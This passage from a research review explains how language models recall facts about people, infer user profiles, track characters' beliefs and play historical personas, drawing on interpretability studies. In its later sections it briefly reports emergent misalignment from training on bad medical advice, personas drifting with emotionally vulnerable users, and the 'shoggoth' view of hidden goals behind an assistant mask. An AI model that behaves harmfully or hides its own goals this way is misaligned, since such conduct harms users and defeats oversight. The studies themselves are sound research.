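Rohweder and colleagues also split the formula into a constant part and a part that depends on the subject. In a test on 24 athletes, the constant part for "sport" alone gave the right sport for 6. Adding the usual subject part raised this to 22, and adding the subject part from the formula for playing position instead raised it to 21. So the constant part supplies most of what is specific to the question, and the subject part supplies information about the athlete that works for either question. This fits the additive account, at least for two closely related questions.

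A high score for this method doesn't always mean that the model knows the fact. The test counts only the first token of the answer, and when asked which university people attended, OLMo gave "University" as that token for 54 of 91 people. The model can also confuse people with similar names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral readout ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five tokens, apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel.

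Linear decoding can also find a stored fact at a subject's name when the model writes something else. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then left the sentence for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2 per cent of 11,891 such cases, but the linear formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked that answer first in 54 per cent.

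### Tracing the whole circuit

Linear decoding leaves out the components between the name and the answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, mapped them by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output, and an edge connects any two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. They set the contribution of each edge $e$ to zero in turn and calculated

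$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. If the score was below a threshold, they removed the edge for good. The edges that survived form the knowledge circuit.

In GPT-2 medium, circuits with less than 10 per cent of the model's edges put the right answer among the top ten tokens 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the full model. Random circuits of the same size never did so. On facts that the researchers had not used to choose the edges, the circuits scored 47 per cent and the full model 44 per cent. For people's native languages, the circuit scored 76 per cent and the full model 50 per cent. Yao and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuit add noise. But a circuit that only raised the scores of common languages would also do well on a top-ten test, so the result is weak evidence that the circuit contains facts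 about particular people.

Individual circuits contained heads like those Chughtai and colleagues describe. For the prompt "The official language of France is", a head in layer 14 attended to the relation and produced words such as "language". Another head in the same layer attended to "France", and its output already contained "French". After the MLP in layer 17 combined these signals, "French" was the model's top token.

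An attention head can also select the wrong answer when the right one is available. When a prompt asked for the currency of Malaysia, both "Ringgit" and the wrong answer "Malaysian" had built up by layer 15, where a head extracted "Malaysian". A model may likewise give a false answer about a person because it fails to select a fact it has stored.

### Questions that take two facts

Some questions require one fact to find another. To name the currency of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country, a model could first retrieve France, which researchers call the bridge entity, and then look up France's currency. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the same answer when they deleted the words about his home country. It had apparently combined his name with "currency" directly, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps.

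Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for bridge entities inside GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions that needed two to four facts. They inserted vectors from each layer into a separate prompt and checked which entities the model then named. In two-step questions, the order in which entities appeared across layers was consistent with step-by-step retrieval. In longer chains, the final answer often became readable first. For four-step questions in Llama 3, it appeared at the last position at layer 4.24 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once and that later attention layers choose among them. But these early readings are noisy, and some may be guesses that the rest of the computation happens to confirm.

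Language models often fail multi-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. When Llama 3 answered every single-step question in a chain correctly, it also answered 59 per cent of the two-step questions and 41 per cent of the four-step questions correctly. The figures for GPT-J were 44 and 19 per cent.

Studies of training help explain why. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small transformers failed on new combinations of facts until training included examples that simply map the bridge entity to itself. Without these examples, the bridge entity produced by the first step didn't work as input to the second. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports that most models scored close to chance on questions about a birth year that required an intermediate person. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion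 weights and a trillion tokens of training text, did better than chance, and 500 tokens of background text mostly removed that advantage. These limits apply when a model must answer at once. A model that first writes down the bridge entity has two simpler questions to answer. The results also don't show what the largest current models can do.

Two-step recall makes active modelling harder to recognise, because it also produces an intermediate result, such as the country a model recalls on the way to Mugler's currency. An intermediate result is evidence of active modelling only if it changes with the story, as a record of where Darwin last saw his beetle would. Mugler's country is a fixed fact about him, so recalling it isn't evidence of modelling.

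### From "Michael Jordan" to "basketball"

Research on Pythia 2.8B traces how the model gets from the name to the answer when given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The first attention layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan". The next few MLP layers then make his sport readable from the activations at "Jordan", before the model reaches the word "plays".

The remaining steps take place at "of". The most important relation head there raises "games" most, with "soccer" 6th, "tennis" 9th and "basketball" only 31st. A subject head in layer 22 attends to the name and raises "basketball", the only sport it extracts. A mixed head in the same layer uses both the name and the rest of the prompt. Through this head, the name raises "basketball" slightly more than "football" (0.40 to 0.35), while the rest of the prompt raises "games" slightly more than "basketball" (1.08 to 1.03). In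 total, the head raises "basketball" by 1.43 and "games" by 1.35. The MLP layers raise sports in general, and "basketball" has the highest score when the model adds up all the contributions.

If the prompt ended with "is from the country of" instead, the vector at "Jordan" would be the same, and some subject heads would still raise the score of "basketball". But the relation heads and MLP layers would raise the scores of countries. A head in layer 17 that extracts "USA" from the same vector would also attend more strongly to the name. Together, these contributions should put "USA" ahead of "basketball".

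## How tracking a person's beliefs differs from recalling facts

A model can name Michael Jordan's sport because training stored that fact in its weights. Its weights contain nothing about most of the people it encounters in ordinary use, such as the user or a newly invented character, so whatever it represents about them must come at least partly from the prompt. Researchers have found that models infer profiles of their users and track what characters in short stories know and believe.

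### Profiles that a model infers from a conversation

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model infers that the user is French and gives the rate for the euro. It has to infer the user's nationality from the conversation because the weights don't contain it, but the inference relies on a stored association between the Eiffel Tower and France. An inferred profile therefore lies somewhere between recall and active modelling.

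In work from 2024, Chen and colleagues used linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal vectors of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, as Metzgar describes in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*. Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar directions in the residual streams of several chatbots with public weights in *What Kind of User Are You?*.

A probe trained on users' real ages or genders can miss what the model has inferred, because the model may be wrong about the user. Choi and colleagues, who work at the research lab Transluce, therefore measured what they call a revealed belief. They added a follow-up request to the conversation, such as "Write a hypothetical but realistic obituary about me", and collected $N$ answers. Another model then judged which attribute each answer assumed, and did so $m$ times with the options in a different order. The revealed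 belief is the average of its judgements:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j(a \mid y_n)$$

Here $p_j(a \mid y_n)$ is the probability that the judge gives to attribute $a$ (for example, "female") after reading answer $y_n$.

Choi and colleagues then trained a decoder, a language model that receives the internal vectors of the model under study and answers written questions about the user. On real conversations, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, so it was better at predicting that belief than the user's actual gender. Revealed beliefs are hard to measure, however, because the request itself can bias the result. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the main character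 was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. For real conversations, they found only two requests that avoided this bias, and these worked only for gender and only in the 8-billion-weight model.

A probe may also respond to a word in the prompt rather than to information about a person. Metzgar tested for this by telling LLaMA-2-13B-Chat that its conversation partner was either "a human" or "an AI". The best probe identified the label 79.5 per cent of the time. When the same words appeared only as a meaningless code word for the session, the best probe was right 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Metzgar shifted the vectors along the probes' directions towards "human", the model's replies contained more questions and more phrases about mental states.

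These profiles list traits, which don't determine what someone believes at a given moment. A model might infer from a conversation that its user is an elderly English naturalist, but this wouldn't help it predict which drawer the user will open to find a beetle. To make that prediction, it has to track what the user has and hasn't seen.

### How a model keeps track of who knows what

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that a model has to represent the beliefs, intentions and desires of characters to continue a story about them, and that continuing Barack Obama's speeches similarly requires a model of Obama. But a model has read many of Obama's speeches, so it could continue a new one largely from stored knowledge about him. Stories about characters invented for the prompt are a cleaner test of belief tracking, because the model has read nothing about those characters. Even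 then, knowing that a model needs to represent their beliefs doesn't explain how it does so.

Prakash and colleagues studied this with CausalToM, a dataset of simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and it is told to answer "unknown" if that person neither filled the container nor saw it being filled. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, was right about 95 per cent of the time.

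The researchers propose that the model labels each item with an *ordering ID*, which records whether it is the first or second of its type in the story. Bob is character 1, the bottle is object 1 and beer is drink 1, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2. These labels occupy a small part of the vector at each word and don't depend on which names or drinks the story uses.

The model then uses the labels in *lookbacks*, in which it copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside content that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and compares it with keys formed from the addresses. The head attends to the position where they match and copies the content from there to the later token.

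For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the process has three steps:

1. While reading the story, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". The vector there now links character 2, object 2 and drink 2.
2. The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question supply pointers to character 2 and object 2. At the last token, attention matches these with the address at "coffee" and retrieves the label "drink 2". This is the *binding lookback*.
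3. The label "drink 2" now serves as a pointer itself. Attention finds the word with that label and retrieves its content, "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

Models may learn this arrangement because they process a story before they reach the question. Enrichment at a person's name also prepares information before the question is clear, but it draws facts from the weights, whereas a lookback organises information from the story.

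### A swap that produces an unexpected drink

The three steps imply that, for part of the computation, the last token holds the label of the answer but not the answer itself. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching activations between paired stories. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla then fills the cup with coffee, so the correct answer about Carla's cup is "coffee", which is drink 2. In the other story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with a different drink, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea", which is drink 1.

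The researchers copied the last token's vector from the run on the tea story into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

The model's answer, "beer", is not correct for either prompt. The answer would have been "tea" if the vector contained that word, and "coffee" if the vector had no effect. "Beer" makes sense if the vector contained only "drink 1", because beer is drink 1 in the original story. This result is therefore much better evidence for the proposed mechanism than an ordinary patch that moves an answer from one run to another.

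Similar tests, with 80 cases each, located the other steps in Llama-3-70B:

| Position | Layers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Words for characters and objects | 20–34 | Their ordering IDs |
| Words for drinks | 33–38 | Addresses, and the drink's own ordering ID |
| Last token | 34–52 | Ordering ID of the answer |
| Last token | After 56 | The answer itself |

One of these tests checked whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. The researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and objects while keeping the vectors at the drinks fixed. This changed the pointers but not the addresses, and the model gave the other drink. When the vectors at the drinks could change too, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the pointers and addresses changed together and still matched.

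In several tests, replacing a small part of the vector was enough. If $h_o$ is the vector from the original run and $h_c$ the one from the other run, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\,h_o$$

where $W$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace, and $I - W$ keeps the rest.

### What changes when one character can see another

In the stories described so far, neither character can see what the other does. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know that the cup contains coffee, so the answer about his belief should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback that handles this, the *visibility lookback*. The model forms a label at the sentence that describes who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of the label to retrieve information from that sentence.

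To test this, they copied vectors from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which they couldn't. Between layers 10 and 23, replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence changed the answer. After layer 31, replacing those at the question and answer tokens changed it. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both did. This is what we would expect from a lookback, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The researchers are less sure what information the lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched.

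One weakness of CausalToM as a test of belief tracking is that its characters never hold false beliefs. They are either right about what a container holds or have no belief about it. A model could therefore answer many questions by tracking the contents of each container and using the characters only to decide when to say "unknown". Prakash and colleagues also tried BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs. They found similar steps at similar depths in Llama-3-70B, but could repeat only some of the experiments. The information also lay in different subspaces, so the same mechanism may not use the same internal directions in every kind of story.

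Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results on CausalToM. But with three characters instead of two, none of the three models could reliably answer questions that depended on who could see whom.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sally-Anne stories require a model to tell apart what a character believes and what is now true. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether models have a special mechanism for this or use one that also works on things without minds. They compared three tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

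- *Belief.* Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue, unless she saw it move.
- *Photograph.* Someone photographs the truck either before or after Bob moves it. The question is where the photograph shows it.
- *Code.* A Python program makes `b` from a list called `a`, then changes an item in `a`. If the program used `b = a.copy()`, then `b` keeps the old item. If it used `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` shows the new item.

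In each task, a representation of the world, such as a belief or a photograph, can become out of date, which the researchers call divergence. Psychologists have long used the photograph task as a comparison for false beliefs. In many brain-imaging studies, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers dispute that this brain area is specialised for reasoning about minds.

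Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, with its output from a paired prompt. They scored each head by

$$s = \bigl[f^*(c) - f^*(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(c) - f(t)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model's score for an answer in the normal run and $f^*$ its score after the replacement. The correct answer is $t$, and $c$ is the answer that the replacement should favour if the head carries the information in question. If "Juniper Lane" trails "Elm Avenue" by 6 before the replacement and by 2 afterwards, the head scores 4.

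To find heads that carry divergence, they used pairs of prompts with the same correct answer. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one prompt, and watch it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. She will go to Elm Avenue in both. But if a head signals that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output into the prompt where she watches should make the model favour Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in that prompt. As in the beer experiment, this answer is wrong for both prompts. Other pairs kept divergence the same and changed the answer.

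The heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, and those that mattered most for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the scores for divergence and for the answer correlated at only 0.21, so the two properties depend mostly on different heads. When both properties changed at once, the heads' scores correlated at 0.98 with the sum of their scores in the separate tests.

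The same heads tended to matter in all three tasks:

| Tasks compared | Correlation for divergence | Correlation for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

### Steering beliefs with a signal from photographs

High correlations show that the same heads matter in each task, but those heads might still carry different signals. Sahin and colleagues therefore took the signal from one task and used it in another. They chose 22 divergence heads and calculated how each head's average output differed between up-to-date and out-of-date prompts. They then changed the head's output $z$ to

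$$z' = z + k\,\lVert d_T\rVert\,\frac{d_S}{\lVert d_S\rVert}$$

Here $d_S$ is the difference in the task that supplies the signal, and $d_T$ is the difference in the task to be influenced. The change takes its direction from one task and its size from the other. The sign $k$ is 1 for out-of-date prompts and −1 for up-to-date ones, so the change always pushes towards the opposite condition.

On the belief prompts, the signal from photographs moved the scores towards the wrong location by 23.2, the signal from beliefs by 20.9 and the signal from code by 15.6, all measured against random changes of the same size. The belief signal did no better than the photograph signal, even though the researchers had calculated it from the same prompts they tested it on, which should have given it an advantage. Giving each head another head's signal had almost no effect.

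The signals were less interchangeable in other directions. On photograph prompts, the belief signal had 68 per cent of the effect of the photograph signal, and the code signal had 23 per cent. On code prompts, the belief and photograph signals had 36 and 39 per cent of the effect of the code signal. The tasks seem to share an important part of the divergence signal, but not all of it.

Sahin and colleagues also found evidence that the signal works by directing attention. When Alice's belief was false, the retrieval heads placed 11.5 per cent of their attention on the truck's old location and 3.5 per cent on its new one. Subtracting a divergence direction from the residual stream after layer 41 reversed this preference, and adding the direction to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect. Attention is evidently only part of the explanation, because the model switched to the other location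 in only 5 per cent of the false-belief prompts and 31 per cent of the true-belief ones, even though the changes were four times as large as the natural difference.

In the stories, the heads might instead be tracking word order, because a character with an out-of-date belief always expects the location mentioned first. The code task separated these explanations, and the divergence heads still affected the answer when it was in the same position in both programs. Their outputs also reflected whether `b` was a separate copy, even when the item in question had never changed. The signal may therefore mean something like "use the stored version" rather than "this item is out of date".

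Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal selects either the old or the current information, and that a lookback then fetches it. Nobody has tested the two mechanisms together. In Gemma-2-27B, the researchers found similar groups of heads for beliefs and photographs but did not repeat the steering experiments.

### How recall and belief tracking compare

The studies suggest several differences between recalling a fact about someone, inferring a profile of a user and tracking a character's belief:

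| | Recalling a stored fact | Inferring a user profile | Tracking a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | The weights | Clues in the conversation and stored associations | Events in the prompt |
| Effect of earlier text | Slight during lookup at the name | Strong | Strong, including who saw what |
| Position | Last token of the name, then the end of the prompt | Readable where the model is about to reply | Words for characters, objects and places, then the end of the prompt |
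| Depth | Lookup mostly in early layers, extraction later | Often readable from one middle layer | Middle layers, with the answer retrieved later |
| Effect of a new event | None on the stored fact | Should change if the event is a clue about the user | Should change only if the person learns of the event |

Layer depth is weak evidence of whether a model is recalling a fact or tracking a belief. Pythia 2.8B looked up athletes' sports in its early layers, whereas the divergence heads in Qwen2.5-14B begin about 60 per cent of the way through the network. But recall also ends with attention heads in later layers, so an experimenter who looked only at those heads could easily mistake one process for the other. A more useful test is whether the information came from the model's weights or from the story.

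A better test is how a record changes after a new event. When Francis moves the beetle, a record of the beetle's location should change whether or not Darwin is watching, but a record of where Darwin thinks it is should change only if he sees the move or hears about it. Experimenters who used only one version of the story might mistake a record of the beetle's location for a record of Darwin's belief.

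Some models seem to represent what a character believes separately from what is true. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on two models with about 7 billion weights. Using linear probes on the models' internal vectors, the researchers could read what the main character believed and, separately, what was true. Changing the vectors along the probes' directions also changed how well the models did on belief-tracking tasks, including some that the researchers had not used to train the probes.

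The comparison in the table combines results from different models and prompts. The studies of belief tracking used ordinary names such as Bob and Alice, so they don't show how recall and belief tracking interact when a story is about someone famous. Researchers could study both processes in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has nearly the same entity cells as the base model and answered 95 per cent of the CausalToM questions correctly when the characters couldn't see each other. Llama 3.1 8B appears in many studies of recall but would be a poor choice, because even its instruction-tuned version was right only 31 per cent of the time when the answer depended on who could see whom.

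### Tracking a belief is not having one

If many of the same attention heads handle Alice's false belief and an old photograph, their activity is not evidence that the model simulates Alice's mind, since a photograph has no mind to simulate. This can still count as active modelling rather than recall, because the model uses these heads to work out what Alice believes from the events in the story. Sahin and colleagues add that their experiments don't rule out further circuits that deal only with beliefs.

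The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found is also very limited. In the story about the drinks, the model represents Carla's belief as a link between a character, a cup and a drink. Similarly, a novelist's list of which characters know who committed a murder records their knowledge without having any itself. Prakash and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience.

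It is also unclear how far these mechanisms extend beyond simple stories. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates with one change in each, and did not test beliefs about other people's beliefs. They cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o answered 9 per cent of questions correctly on stories chosen to be difficult, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. Newer models may do better, but van Duijn and colleagues report that models that do well on standard tests still tend to fail when the format changes slightly. For example, a model may give the false-belief answer to a story that resembles the Sally-Anne test even though the character saw the object move. Van Duijn and colleagues also know of no experiment that has altered a model's representation of someone's belief during a live interaction, such as a cooperative card game, to see whether the model's actions change.

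Psychologists disagree about how people track each other's beliefs. According to theory-theory, people predict what others will do by applying general rules about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's place. Lookbacks and divergence signals look more like rules than imagination, so they give little support to the worry that a model tracking Alice's belief creates a second mind. Van Duijn and colleagues think it is unclear whether either theory describes language models, but they see a parallel with simulation when a model writes as a character.

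## What changes inside when a model speaks as a historical person

A language model playing Charles Darwin may state that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that Victorian physicists wrongly believed existed. In its usual role as an assistant, the same model would call the statement false. The model may represent the same things as true in both roles, even though it says different things.

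Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by applying truth probes to models in character. Their Darwin prompt set the scene in about 1882, specified careful, modest Victorian prose, and listed subjects he knew nothing about, including DNA. A model that then denies knowing about DNA may only be following the instruction, so its denial is weak evidence that it has worked out what a naturalist in 1882 could have known.

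### Two lists of false statements

The study used 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Anthropic's Claude wrote 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false today but the person would probably have accepted. It also wrote 120 *era-false* statements on matching topics, which the person would have rejected. Because the statements in both lists are false, a truth probe should score the lists about equally unless the persona affects the scores.

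The lists record what Claude thinks Darwin believed, which may not always be right. The instructions for his list gave phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning objects, as an example of a suitable theory, although chemists had largely abandoned the idea before he was born.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, then applied it to the vector at the last token of each new statement. To compare models, they converted each raw score $s$ to a common scale:

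$$z = \frac{s - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of known false and true statements, so a typical falsehood gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. If those averages were −2 and 2, a raw score of −1 would become 0.25.

### How far each method moves the probe

Prompting was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B speak as the person in every answer about name, birthplace, era and occupation, but the researchers found little change in what the model represented as true.

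They also gave the model up to 32 first-person answers about someone's life without naming the person. With all 32, it adopted the right identity about half the time. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for the more famous people and zero for some obscure ones, which suggests that the model can play a person only if it has stored enough about them to recognise them.

Sturgeon and colleagues went further than prompting by training the model in three ways. First, they fine-tuned it on 300 answers in the persona's voice. Second, they used Open Character Training, which starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. This method trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its usual ones, then trains it on descriptions of itself written in character. The third kind of training involved no historical person. They trained the model on bad medical advice,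 which can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations (emergent misalignment), and then tested it on harmful falsehoods such as Holocaust denial.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

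The last two columns come from conversations in which the model had already stated a false claim. In one, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model usually gave up the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as the persona. It wasn't giving way to every objection, because it defended 64.9 per cent of statements that were accepted in the persona's time and are true today.

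The order of the three shifts is more reliable than the differences in their size. The 0.124 for character training compares era-believed with era-false statements, while the 0.28 comes from different statements and a deeper layer. At that deeper layer, character training scored 0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model. With the original model's probe, it scored only 0.04, but this rose to 0.39 after the researchers recalibrated the probe's scale. Character training evidently moves the representation, but it is hard to say how far.

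Character training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning produced no significant extra fall in the probe's scores for truths rejected in the persona's era.

Training on bad medical advice had the largest effect, and the amount of training doesn't explain why. Training Llama on 7,049 examples to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace moved her false beliefs by 0.17, while training it on the same number of examples of bad advice moved harmful falsehoods by 0.44. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's own view of the world.

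### The persona protects its own errors

The role does leave a trace in the representation of truth even when the model is only prompted. At layer 30, the raw scores of era-believed statements fell by 0.91 on average when the model took on a persona, while those of era-false statements fell by 1.88. The difference is what Sturgeon and colleagues call the protection gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{false}} = -0.91 - (-1.88) = 0.97$$

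The gap between the two sets of false statements is more informative than the raw scores because it compares statements in the same format. A lower raw score does not by itself mean that the model treats a statement as less likely to be true. The format of the input can shift all the scores, and even scores for simple facts that are true in every era fell by 2.38. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for prompting and was positive for all 15 personas.

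These raw units make the effect look bigger than it is. For ordinary fine-tuning at layer 30, the gap was only about 8 per cent of the distance between the era-false statements and statements that were true both then and now. The persona makes its own errors look slightly less false than other errors, but not true.

Part of the gap may also have little to do with the particular person. When the researchers gave 32 biographical answers from the right person to Llama, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88. The gap was 0.67 with answers from the other 14 personas and about 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts. Much of the effect in Llama could therefore be a general tilt towards older ideas. In the smaller Qwen3 8B, only the right person's biography produced a positive gap.

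### Conversations that reverse the probe

Much larger changes appear in Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a factuality probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with both the right answer $a^+$ and the wrong answer $a^-$ filled in. If $\phi$ is the probe's score, the margin over a set of questions is

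$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If a question's right answer scores 2 and its wrong answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of reversed answers made the margin negative. The probe might have been detecting the answer expected of the model instead of the facts, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day examples. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras still reversed, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

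In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side's lines. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the readings very little, so unusual content alone was not enough to cause the swings. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model's representations adapt to the part it is playing than that its beliefs change.

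Their results don't necessarily contradict those of Sturgeon and colleagues. The Darwin prompt only describes a character, while in the replayed conversations the model's side asserted the claims over several turns. The two studies also read their probes at different places, though Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. A long conversation in which Darwin defends the aether, which neither study tried, might move statements about the aether much further than the prompt did.

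The swings make truth probes harder to interpret in any role-play. If the readings depend on which character the model is playing, a high score for a false statement could mean that the model itself treats the statement as true, or only that the character would believe it.

### Where the personas lie

A role could also change properties other than truth. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how whole personas differ inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and naturalist to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the middle-layer vectors over the rest to get a vector for the role.

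A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the directions along which such vectors differ most. Although the vectors have thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles. The first direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the model's default assistant persona.

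Lu and colleagues then defined an Assistant Axis, which points from the average role to the default persona:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r$$

Here $h_r$ is the vector for role $r$, $R$ is the number of role vectors, and $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average when the model answers as itself. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on a role completely and stop describing itself as an AI. Steering it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted away from the assistant end without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

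These directions probably come from the text models first learn from, because Lu and colleagues found nearly the same ones in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A model asked to play Darwin would therefore already have a region for characters like him.

We can learn much less from the map about Darwin's mind. The roles were types of character, and averaging hundreds of answers keeps what they share, such as tone and attitude, but loses what is specific to any one question. Even in ordinary assistant answers, the persona directions accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in the vectors. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. We could use a vector for "naturalist" to identify what sort of speaker the model is playing, but not to find out what that speaker thinks about a particular subject, such as earthworms.

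### What, if anything, is behind the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, with which users then mainly interact. If so, a model playing Darwin may be switching from one character to another. On this account, it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's beliefs, or Darwin's, without attributing them to the network that simulates both characters.

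Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any goals of its own, apart from those of the character it plays. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, an alien agent wears the Assistant as a mask. In the operating-system view, at the other extreme, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character to use, or one humanlike character might be acting another. For example, when a model is asked to play Darwin, the Assistant could be the character playing him.

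One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can appear outside its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many such prompts, the version before assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which view is right, since the Assistant's traits might simply affect everything the model writes, including Darwin's lines.

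*ANIMASK* (2026) reports something similar in fiction, with six models playing characters in replays of forty books and scripts. The characters remained recognisable, but the plots moved away from the originals in similar directions. The models' default behaviour already covered most of what the characters called for, and where the two differed, it limited what the models did. If a model playing Darwin gives an opinion on something he never discussed, the opinion may therefore be the Assistant's usual one in Victorian prose, rather than a recalled fact about Darwin or a prediction based on his views.

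### Playing Darwin and realising him

Philosophers disagree about when a model merely plays a character and when it has the character's mental states. Berger and Dung (2026) compare several answers in *Mask or Mind?*. The best-known comes from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that chatbots only play roles. Just as we can say that Hamlet believed Claudius was behind the curtain without thinking that the actor believed it, we can describe what a simulated Darwin believes without attributing the belief to the model. But an actor has a life offstage, whereas Shanahan and colleagues consider the model's behaviour "role play all the way down". According to Berger and Dung, Shanahan later allowed that some chatbots might be best described as having beliefs.

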